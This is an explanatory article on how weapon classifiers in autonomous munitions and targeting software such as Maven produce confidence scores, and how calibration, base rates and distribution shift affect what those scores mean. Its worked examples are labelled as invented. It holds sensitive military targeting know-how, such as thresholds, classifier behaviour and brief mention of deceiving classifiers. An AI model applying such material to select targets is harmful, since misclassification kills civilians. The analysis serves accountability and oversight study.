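# Confidence Scores, Explanations and Audit Logs in Autonomous Weapon Systems

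## What can a weapon's classifier tell the people responsible for it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives as early types the Goalkeeper and Phalanx air defence guns, which stay close to their users and fire at one simple class of object, incoming projectiles. Some newer weapons travel far from the people who launch them and pick out vehicles in camera images using machine learning, in which software derives its rules from many labelled examples. A classifier is the component that assigns a sensor reading to a category, such as "tank" or "civilian truck".

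Classifiers make mistakes, and the people who build, launch and supervise the weapon are responsible for the consequences. Besides a category, the software can give them a confidence score, some explanation of what produced the classification, and a log for later inquiry. How useful these are depends on who receives them and what that person can still change. Simpler devices produce none of them. A landmine, which some classifications count as an autonomous weapon, goes off when the load on its pressure sensor passes a fixed value.

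### From sensor to engagement

Kayser and Pletsch divide automatic target recognition in autonomous weapons into three stages: sensors collect data, software fuses and analyses them, and the weapon applies force if the result matches a target profile, the set of conditions that trigger an attack. The second stage involves several operations, as in the hypothetical case of a loitering munition that carries a camera and targets tanks. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to crash into.

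Detection software searches each video frame for patches that may contain an object. One method looks for anomalies such as strong contrast, bright spots or unusual texture, and another compares the pixels with stored images of the target. The software outputs a box with coordinates. An operator with a video link could see the box on a screen, and a recorder could keep the frame, the time and the coordinates.

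*Classification.* The classifier takes the patch inside the box and computes a score for every category in its list, say 0.91 for tank, 0.07 for truck and 0.02 for bus. The category with the highest score becomes the label, and that score becomes the confidence score. Designers can display all three numbers, the top one, or only the word "tank". If they display only the word, a vehicle that scored 0.48 for tank and 0.47 for truck would look the same on the screen. Storing the full list in a log would take almost no space.

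Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object with a position and a speed. The object's scores change as it turns or passes behind trees. If three frames give scores of 0.91, 0.62 and 0.88 for "tank", the highest exceeds a threshold of 0.9, but the average, 0.80, does not. A stored score of 0.91 therefore means little unless the log also records how the software combined the scores.

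In the comparison step, the weapon checks the result against its conditions. The label must be on the list of permitted targets, the score must reach the threshold, the position must be inside the permitted area, and the time limit must not have run out. If the score is too low, the software can abstain, meaning it withholds the label and the munition keeps searching. This step produces a yes or a no, along with any condition that failed, and both are easy to show and store.

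During engagement, the flight computer steers the munition to the tracked position and the warhead explodes. The only things left to record are the steering commands, the time of impact and perhaps a last image.

A confidence score covers only the classifier's own step, but an error at one step can carry over to the next. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) warn of a "domino effect" between linked components, and say investigators may struggle to find the cause because the links are not always direct. In the invented case, a tracker that confused the two vehicles as they passed each other would attach the tank's score to the truck, and the munition would hit the truck even though the classifier had been right.

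### Label, score, explanation and log

Discussions of "transparent" weapons often confuse four things. The label is the category the classifier assigns. The confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the classifier attaches to the label. Only testing can show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that labels scored 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. An explanation is an output meant to show why the classifier gave its label, such as a heat map laid over the image or the sentence "turret and tracks visible". Explanations often require a separate computation, so they can misrepresent the one that produced the label. An audit log is a time-stamped, tamper-evident record of what the system sensed, computed and did, and of what people did with the system.

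Confidence scores, explanations and audit logs cannot replace one another. A score of 0.97 does not explain why the classifier chose a label, and nobody can work out the classifier's error rate from a heat map centred on the turret. A log may contain every score and still not show the reasons for a label. But if it also holds the original image and identifies the exact software version, investigators can run the classifier again and compute an explanation months later. An explanation meant for a review therefore need not exist at the moment of the attack, unlike one meant for an operator.

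In targeting, "score" can also mean a number used to rank people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli database that assigns people a risk score based on their calling and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of address, and ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. This information about Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Such a score ranks people for attention and is different from the confidence attached to a reading of one image, although the two could look identical on a screen.

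### Weapons that attack and software that advises

Lavender is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides on the attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that labels a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. A score or explanation on a screen therefore has an obvious recipient when the system supports a human decision, but may have none when the weapon is autonomous.

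The same equipment can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. In the manual mode of the US Patriot air defence missile system, as Blanchard and Bruun describe it, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it by itself. Blanchard and Bruun argue that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it, can combine with pressure for speed to effectively turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves whatever appears. Conn and colleagues go further and would assess each autonomous function separately, because a focus on "autonomous weapons" lets harmful support software escape scrutiny. They are right about scrutiny, but the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons still matters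 for confidence scores, because it determines whether anyone is in a position to read them.

### What the law asks of people

Three rules of international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and other military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precautions require those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. These duties bind people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. Blanchard and Bruun find that states agreed on this in their talks at the United Nations. The law does allow people to use automated tools to help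 meet these duties, though how far they may rely on them is in dispute. A classifier's label answers at most part of the legal question, since "Tank, 0.91" doesn't indicate whether a family is sheltering next to the tank or whether its crew is surrendering.

### Before, during and after the attack

Users of an autonomous weapon make their legal assessment before they activate it, when no score for the coming encounter exists yet. A commander can have a record of how scores behaved in tests and use it to choose a threshold, an area and a duration. Kayser and Pletsch report that some existing weapons require the user to set rules and limits for each mission, while others come with several pre-programmed modes. They prefer mission-by-mission settings, which force the user to think about the limits.

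A made-up calculation shows why the threshold cannot be chosen alone. Suppose that, in tests on 1,000 tanks and 1,000 civilian trucks, a threshold of 0.80 lets through 950 tanks and 40 trucks, and a threshold of 0.95 lets through 800 tanks and 8 trucks. Suppose also that the classifier performs as well in the field as in the tests, examines each vehicle once, and has a munition for every vehicle that passes. The expected results are:

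| Vehicles in the area | Threshold | Tanks attacked | Trucks attacked | Trucks as a share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks, 500 trucks | 0.80 | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |
| 10 tanks, 500 trucks | 0.95 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 10 tanks, 10 trucks | 0.80 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 10 tanks, 10 trucks | 0.95 | 8 | 0.08 | 1% |

Here, choosing a better area helps more than setting a stricter threshold. Limiting the duration of use also helps, since every additional hour can bring more traffic past the camera and makes the commander's knowledge of the area older. Blanchard and Bruun note the concern that long use in a changing environment can make the original legal assessment obsolete.

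Once the weapon is active, a supervisor may have a chance to stop it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the interface as the means by which operators monitor a system, adjust its settings and override it. She doubts that people can do this for long, because attention lapses in a passive role, and the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseer is to be ready when it fails. A rule can also require a good interface without requiring confidence scores. Puscas quotes the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which called for "traceable feedback on system status". A display could arguably meet that requirement by showing that the weapon is armed and searching, without showing the classifier's confidence in its label.

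A confidence score on a screen helps only if someone is watching, over a working link, with enough time to act. Jamming cuts that link, and it is also a reason for building autonomy into weapons. Without the link, the onboard software can still compare the score with the threshold and abstain, and it can still log the score. But a classifier that gives an unfamiliar bus a score of 0.97 will not abstain, and a log stored on a loitering munition is likely to be destroyed with it. Data sent before the jamming would survive, but the munition cannot send any while jammed.

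After an attack, reviewers have the data the system stored or transmitted. Kayser and Pletsch treat the ability to explain afterwards both the weapon's behaviour and the human role in the attack as a condition of accountability. Blanchard and Bruun identify two obstacles: the opacity of complex software, and the number of people whose decisions, from design to use, contributed to the result. A classifier's output does not fully address either obstacle. For example, if an officer lowered the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 on the morning of an attack, the score of the vehicle that the munition later hit would not show that decision. Only a record of the settings and of who changed them would reveal it.

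### What is public about systems in use

Ukrainian manufacturers sell autonomy for use when the communication link fails. Wood and colleagues cite TAF Drones, which claims that its "Last Mile module" keeps targeting precise after a loss of communication, under electronic warfare or against a moving target. The claim comes with no error rate, threshold or information on abstention. The makers of the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile say it can capture fixed targets in an emergency without an operator. The figure published for it is the size of the training set, more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues convert this into between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video and ask whether so little is enough. The conversion is not very informative, since well-chosen still images can be more varied than continuous film, but the frame count is no better a guide to how often the missile would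 choose the wrong target.

More is known about the Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision-support software for targeting, built by the data company Palantir. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. It draws on official demonstrations and unpublished company documents. Computer-vision models label potential targets in live satellite or drone video, and each appears on the user's screen in a yellow box. Analysts are responsible for validating the labels. A user can then select a detected target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch its effects. The analysis doesn't mention a confidence score or an explanation beside the box, but the software may well have them, since a demonstration need not show every field.

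Users can also ask a language model about detections in ordinary English. A separate model, the detector, drew the box, so a fluent answer about a vehicle does not necessarily explain its label. The CSIS account does not specify whether the language model has access to the detector's scores.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put Maven's users at over 100,000 in September, up from about 50,000 in January. It also reports the department's AI chief as saying that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That is about 340 a day. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of analytical rigour. Its evidence is that, in a series of exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This comparison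 concerns output, and doesn't measure how many of the yellow boxes were wrong or how many of the wrong ones analysts caught. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when reporters asked about Maven's performance in the Iran war.

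## What does a confidence score mean?

A score of 0.94 beside one of Maven's yellow boxes might not mean a 94% chance that the label is right, though it would look that way. The actual chance depends on how the software computes the score and how common real targets are among the objects the camera passes over.

### From raw outputs to scores

Most current image classifiers are neural networks. A neural network passes the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic, using millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. The last layer produces one raw number for each category, called a logit, which can be of any size and can be negative. The softmax formula turns the logits into scores:

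$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for category $k$, $K$ is the number of categories, and $e$ is about 2.718. Suppose the logits are 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. The three powers of $e$ are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the scores are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding.

The formula keeps every score between 0 and 1 and makes the scores add up to 1. This makes them look like probabilities, but the formula does not compare them with how often the labels are right. It also has no option for "none of these", so a vehicle of a kind not on the list still gets scores for tank, truck and bus, and one of them may be high.

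Any link between the scores and real frequencies has to come from training. Training usually adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each training image is minus the logarithm of the score for the correct category. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that minimising this loss would yield perfectly calibrated scores if the training data were infinite. Real training sets are finite, and a large network can learn to label nearly every image in them correctly. After that, training can still lower the loss by inflating the scores. If the logits in the example doubled to 8, 2 and 0, the score for tank would rise to 0.997 and the loss would fall from 0.07 to 0.003, although the network would be no better at telling a tank from a truck. Its scores would then be too high on new images, where it does make mistakes.

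In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the share of wrong labels on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss got worse because the improvement in labels came at the expense of accurate probabilities.

### Measuring calibration

Written as a formula, calibration means that

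$$P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Testers need many images with known contents to check whether a system's confidence scores are accurate. A single vehicle either is a tank or isn't, so an investigation of one strike cannot establish that 0.94 was the right score.

To check calibration, testers sort the test cases into bins by score. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct labels in each bin against the bin's mean score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a handful of images.

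Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ cases fall in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them with a correct label, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their mean score. Take an invented test with 1,000 detections:

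| Detections | Mean score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 87% | 0.08 | 0.048 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| **1,000** | | | | **ECE = 0.078** |

The scores are off by 7.8 percentage points on average. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, ECE alone doesn't show whether the scores are overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy. Here that is 0.850 − 0.772 = 0.078, which equals the ECE because no bin is underconfident.

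A weapon with a threshold of 0.9 would act only on cases in the top row. Based on the scores in that row, about 30 of the 600 labels should be wrong, but the test found 78. The result for that row is more useful for choosing a threshold than the average over all rows, which includes cases the weapon would never act on.

The result also depends on the bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that a few wide bins bias the estimate, since scores that are too high and too low can cancel inside one bin, while many narrow bins hold so few cases that chance dominates. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, for a version of ECE based on squared gaps, no estimator can be reliable on any finite amount of data without further assumptions. A supplier's claim of "ECE 0.02" means little without the number of bins and a description of the test images.

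Errors can also cancel between categories. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to 50 "tank" labels and 50 "truck" labels, and 40 of the tank labels and all of the truck labels are correct. Overall, 90% are correct, which matches the score. But the weapon attacks only tanks, and only 80% of the tank labels are correct. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes calibration of the top score from calibration for a particular category, and a buyer of this weapon should ask about the second.

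All these measures assume that somebody knows the right answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that standard calibration methods assume one certain label for each test image. If three analysts disagree about a blurred shape in a thermal image and the test set keeps only the majority's view, a calibrated score estimates the chance that the system's answer matches that view, which may be wrong about what was on the ground.

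### Temperature scaling

Overconfident scores can often be repaired without retraining the network. Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give a score of 0.94 for tank. At $T = 2$ they become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the scores become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. "Tank" still comes first, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so accuracy stays the same. But with a threshold of 0.9, the weapon would attack at $T = 1$ and abstain at $T = 2$. A threshold taken from one software version can therefore be wrong for the next if the developer has changed the temperature.

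Developers choose $T$ by finding the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a fresh set of labelled images, called a calibration set. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, this reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer network from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible method, matrix scaling, left the 110-layer network with an ECE of 25.5%, worse than no correction, because it had far too many adjustable numbers for the size of the calibration set.

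*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who used the same formula in 1958 to test whether forecasts with two possible outcomes were calibrated. The paper also proves that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted label.

Mattei and Loureiro also describe a problem that matters when labelled images are scarce. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every top score to 1. A developer who calibrates on 60 clear pictures of tanks and trucks, all of which the classifier identifies correctly, could make an overconfident classifier even more overconfident. Their simple remedy is to forbid any correction that raises confidence.

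### Are modern vision models still overconfident?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks typically had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 4% to 10%, nearly always because the scores were too high. The error grew as they made the networks deeper and wider. A small network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy.

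Four years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found that several recent ones were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. The best included vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate all the patches to one another, whereas older convolutional networks scan for local patterns. Model size and the amount of training data did not explain the difference, so Minderer and colleagues suspected the architecture.

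Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on ImageNet and found that their scores were too low, whereas earlier models' scores had been too high. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. For a weapon that abstains below a threshold, scores that are too low are safer than scores that are too high, because they lead it to pass up valid targets.

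The ImageNet pattern may not hold for a military classifier. It did not hold when Hekler and colleagues adapted models to four sets of medical images. Convolutional models were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation, and on three of the four sets the corrections helped less than on ordinary photographs. Medical image sets are smaller, have few categories, contain many more examples of some categories than of others, and come from special sensors. Military image sets are probably more like these than like photographs from the web.

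Adapting a general model can distort its scores in other ways. CLIP, a widely used model trained on images paired with text, is fairly well calibrated as supplied. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that tuning made its scores too low for the categories used in the tuning and too high for new ones. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) examined methods that adjust CLIP while it is in use. Two of them raised its average accuracy on four difficult test sets from 57% to 60% and 63% respectively, but also raised its ECE from 5% to 12% and 28%.

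Models that combine vision with a language model are mostly overconfident. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found this in all three open model families it tested on questions about medical images, and larger versions did no better. Some studies ask such a model to state its confidence in words, so the answer is generated text rather than a softmax score. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) reports ECE values above 0.25 in most settings for two of the three kinds of model it tested this way. Models trained to reason about images did better.

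Software that finds objects in a whole scene usually filters its raw detections before showing them, for example by removing duplicate boxes. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that this filtering strongly affects calibration. In its tests on animal pictures, the scores for giraffes and elephants were overconfident with the filtering but not without it. The score on an operator's screen may therefore be poorly calibrated even if the classifier alone tested well.

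### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every label a score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated. But its score is useless for deciding which labels to trust, because any threshold accepts either all of them or none. The classifier lacks ranking, which means giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

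$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-)$$

where $C^+$ is the score of the correct answer and $C^-$ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means that some threshold separates all correct answers from all wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, and reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Model A has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, while B has an ECE of 0.4 and an AUROC of 1. An investor who ignores B's predictions at 0.4 never loses. A weapon that used B in the same way would pass over most of its targets but would never hit a wrong one, as long as B reported 0.6 only when it was right.

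Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers to see how accurate each could be if it were allowed to abstain. One vision transformer exceeded 95% accuracy whenever it answered on fewer than half of the images. A large convolutional model was more accurate overall but could not guarantee 95% at any confidence threshold, because too many of its mistakes had very high scores. The transformer would therefore be the better choice for a weapon that relies on abstention.

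Temperature scaling can improve the ranking of confidence scores only when there are three or more categories. With two, it changes the scores but not their order. For example, take one image with logits 2, 0 and −10 and another with 3, 0 and 0. The second has the higher top score at $T = 1$ (0.91 against 0.88), but the first does at $T = 2$ (0.73 against 0.69). Galil and colleagues found that such changes mostly help. But Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, concluded that many popular calibration methods, including temperature scaling, often make mistakes harder to pick out, because aligning average confidence with accuracy also lowers the scores of correct answers. The two groups worked with different networks and images. A developer can check whether temperature scaling helps a given classifier by measuring AUROC before and after applying it.

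### The base rate

Good calibration and good ranking in a test still don't fix what a score means in the field. Suppose a classifier raises an alarm for 95% of military vehicles and for 5% of civilian ones, and consider 1,000 vehicles in each of two areas:

| | Half are military | One in fifty is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 475 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 980 |
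| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 28% |

Both columns describe the same classifier, with the same overall accuracy of 95%. As with the tanks and trucks earlier, the difference is the number of civilian vehicles it could misclassify. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a device that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate in the second area.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation. With $M$ for "military", $C$ for "civilian" and $A$ for "alarm":

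$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A \mid M)\,P(M) + P(A \mid C)\,P(C)}$$

$P(M)$ is the base rate, the share of military vehicles among all vehicles. The rule is easier to apply with odds. An alarm is 19 times as likely for a military vehicle as for a civilian one (0.95 divided by 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 19. Starting odds of 1 to 1 become 19 to 1, a 95% probability that the vehicle is military, while starting odds of 1 to 49 become 19 to 49, or 28%.

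Confidence scores have a base rate built into them, namely that of the training data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed that the scores are therefore not valid where the real proportions differ, and worked out a correction. If the new base rate is known, the software multiplies each score by the ratio of new to old base rate and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

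$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of category $k$ in the training data and $\pi'_k$ its share in the area of use. Take a calibrated score of 0.95 for "military" from a classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds. Where one vehicle in fifty is military, the corrected score is 0.28. An original score of 0.99 becomes 0.67. To end up at 0.95, whether or not the law requires a figure of that kind, the original score would have to be about 0.999, and few tests contain enough images to show that scores so close to 1 are accurate.

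*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) describes the conditions the correction depends on. The original scores must be calibrated, but scores from modern networks often aren't until they are adjusted. Only the proportions of the categories may change, not how each category looks, so crews that hide their tanks under nets break this condition.

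The new base rate also has to be estimated. Saerens and colleagues' procedure can do this from unlabelled images. It corrects the scores using a first guess at the base rate, averages the corrected scores to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimate settles. This works with thousands of images from the area. A loitering munition that has imaged eleven vehicles has too little data for this, so the base rate would have to come from intelligence about the traffic. If the estimate is that one vehicle in fifty is military and the true rate is one in five hundred, a vehicle with a corrected score of 0.95 has only a 65% chance of being military.

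When the base rate is uncertain, testers can report results for several possible rates. For the classifier in the table, they could tell a commander that 83% of alarms are correct if one vehicle in five is military, 28% if one in fifty is, and 4% if one in five hundred is. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proposes a similar approach for medical classifiers, averaging performance over the plausible range of base rates and weighting each kind of error by how serious it is.

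## Do the scores hold up in combat conditions?

Correcting a score for the base rate works only if tanks and trucks look the same in the field as they did in the tests. In combat they often look different. Researchers call this distribution shift: a difference between the data on which developers built and tested a classifier and the data it meets in use. A battlefield can produce several kinds at once:

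- Rain, snow, smoke and dust hide parts of a vehicle or change how warm it looks in a thermal image.
- A classifier trained on vehicles in open grassland may meet them between houses, under trees or on rubble.
- The sensor may look down more steeply than it did in the training images, so that it sees more roof and less side.
- Crews add armour and cages, pile equipment on top, and keep driving vehicles that have lost parts to enemy fire.
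- Camouflage nets hide vehicles, and decoys imitate them.
- Some objects belong to no category on the classifier's list, such as a combine harvester or a new type of rocket launcher.

Attackers have to expect deception. Joshua Hughes, a legal researcher at Lancaster University, notes that camouflage is a lawful ruse of war. An enemy can also try to mislead the classifier itself, and *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) proposes treating high uncertainty as a warning that someone has manipulated a radar image. Unlike weather, an enemy can adapt to a classifier by noticing which vehicles escape attack and copying them.

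### Calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on two collections of clean photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet, and then distorted the test photographs. They applied 16 effects, such as blur, at five intensities each, which gave 80 versions of each test set. They still knew what every photograph contained, so they could compute the expected calibration error (ECE) for each version. The table shows the median ECE and the level that the worst quarter of the versions exceeded:

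| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, uncorrected | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| One network, temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

An ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained networks. Dropout approximates this with one network by running it many times and switching off randomly chosen parts each time.

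Temperature scaling tuned on clean photographs still lowered the typical calibration error on distorted ones, but the error grew as the distortion got stronger. In another test, on records of online advertisements with some entries randomly replaced, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. Good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. A low ECE in a supplier's test report is therefore a poor reason to prefer a classifier for use where nobody has tested it.

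That study tested older, overconfident networks. Some newer networks give scores that are too low, and Hekler and colleagues found that this helps them under shift. Shift raises scores relative to accuracy, so scores that started too low move closer to the network's actual accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test photographs, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

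Temperature scaling can cancel this advantage. It raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer networks, by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two strongest levels of distortion. A developer who uses clear-weather images to correct low scores may therefore remove a safety margin that the weapon would need in fog.

Artificially distorted images are a poor substitute for images taken in new conditions. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that methods using strongly distorted training images did well on distorted test images but poorly on real changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes instead, such as new hospital scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. Models adapted from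 large general-purpose networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further.

Single networks also benefited from adding unrelated pictures to the calibration set, in this case about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary pictures. For ensembles, this often made calibration worse. Improving calibration under shift frequently worsened it on familiar images, so a buyer may have to decide which conditions matter more.

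### High scores for unfamiliar objects

A classifier can still label a blurred truck correctly, but it has no correct label for an object outside its list of categories. The best outcome in that case is a low score.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network cannot guarantee this. In a ReLU network, each layer replaces negative numbers with zero and otherwise does linear arithmetic. Suppose someone multiplies every number in an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. Beyond some point, the logits (the raw outputs before softmax) change in straight lines, each with its own slope. The gaps between them keep widening, so for almost every $x$ there is a category $k$ with

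$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

where $z_k(\alpha x)$ is the logit for category $k$. For example, logits of 2 for tank and 1 for truck give a tank score of 0.73. If both grow fivefold, to 10 and 5, the score is 0.993, although the input has only moved further from anything in the training data. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature merely delays the rise.

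The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so cannot be scaled without limit. The experiments are more relevant. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave CIFAR-10 test photographs a mean score of 0.95. It also gave mean scores of 0.80 to photographs of house numbers, 0.74 to classrooms and 0.83 to random noise, none of which fit its ten categories. A threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also let through 78% of the house numbers.

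Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give all ten categories equal scores when it received noise. Its mean top score dropped to 0.10, the lowest possible value, for noise and to 0.26 for house numbers, but stayed at 0.75 for classrooms. They observed that scores were harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. This is a problem for targeting because an unlisted lorry looks far more like a military truck than noise does.

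*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding a specially designed extra category keeps scores from approaching 1 on inputs extremely far from the training data. The unlisted lorry is not that far from the training data, so the guarantee offers little protection against mislabelling it.

### Target recognition beyond MSTAR

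Much of the public research on recognising military vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received from different angles into an image and works at night and through cloud. The usual dataset is MSTAR, a collection of radar images from the 1990s, on which current networks reach about 99% accuracy. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR.

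MSTAR is an easy test. It covers ten types of vehicle, each in the middle of its image, and most of the public images come from a single grassy location. In the standard experiment, the radar looks down at 17° in the training images and 15° in the test images. Two of the ten types do come in three variants each, which differ in details such as side skirts, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026).

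Liu and colleagues built a larger replacement with 40 types of vehicle, five kinds of surroundings and viewing angles from 15° to 60°. Its scenery and viewpoints are closer to those of real operations, but the vehicles are civilian, and the recorded conditions do not include battle damage, camouflage nets or decoys. Simulated images could fill some gaps, but they differ from measured ones in background, graininess and the way vehicles reflect radar. Armed forces hold unpublished data, so public results cannot establish how a particular weapon performs.

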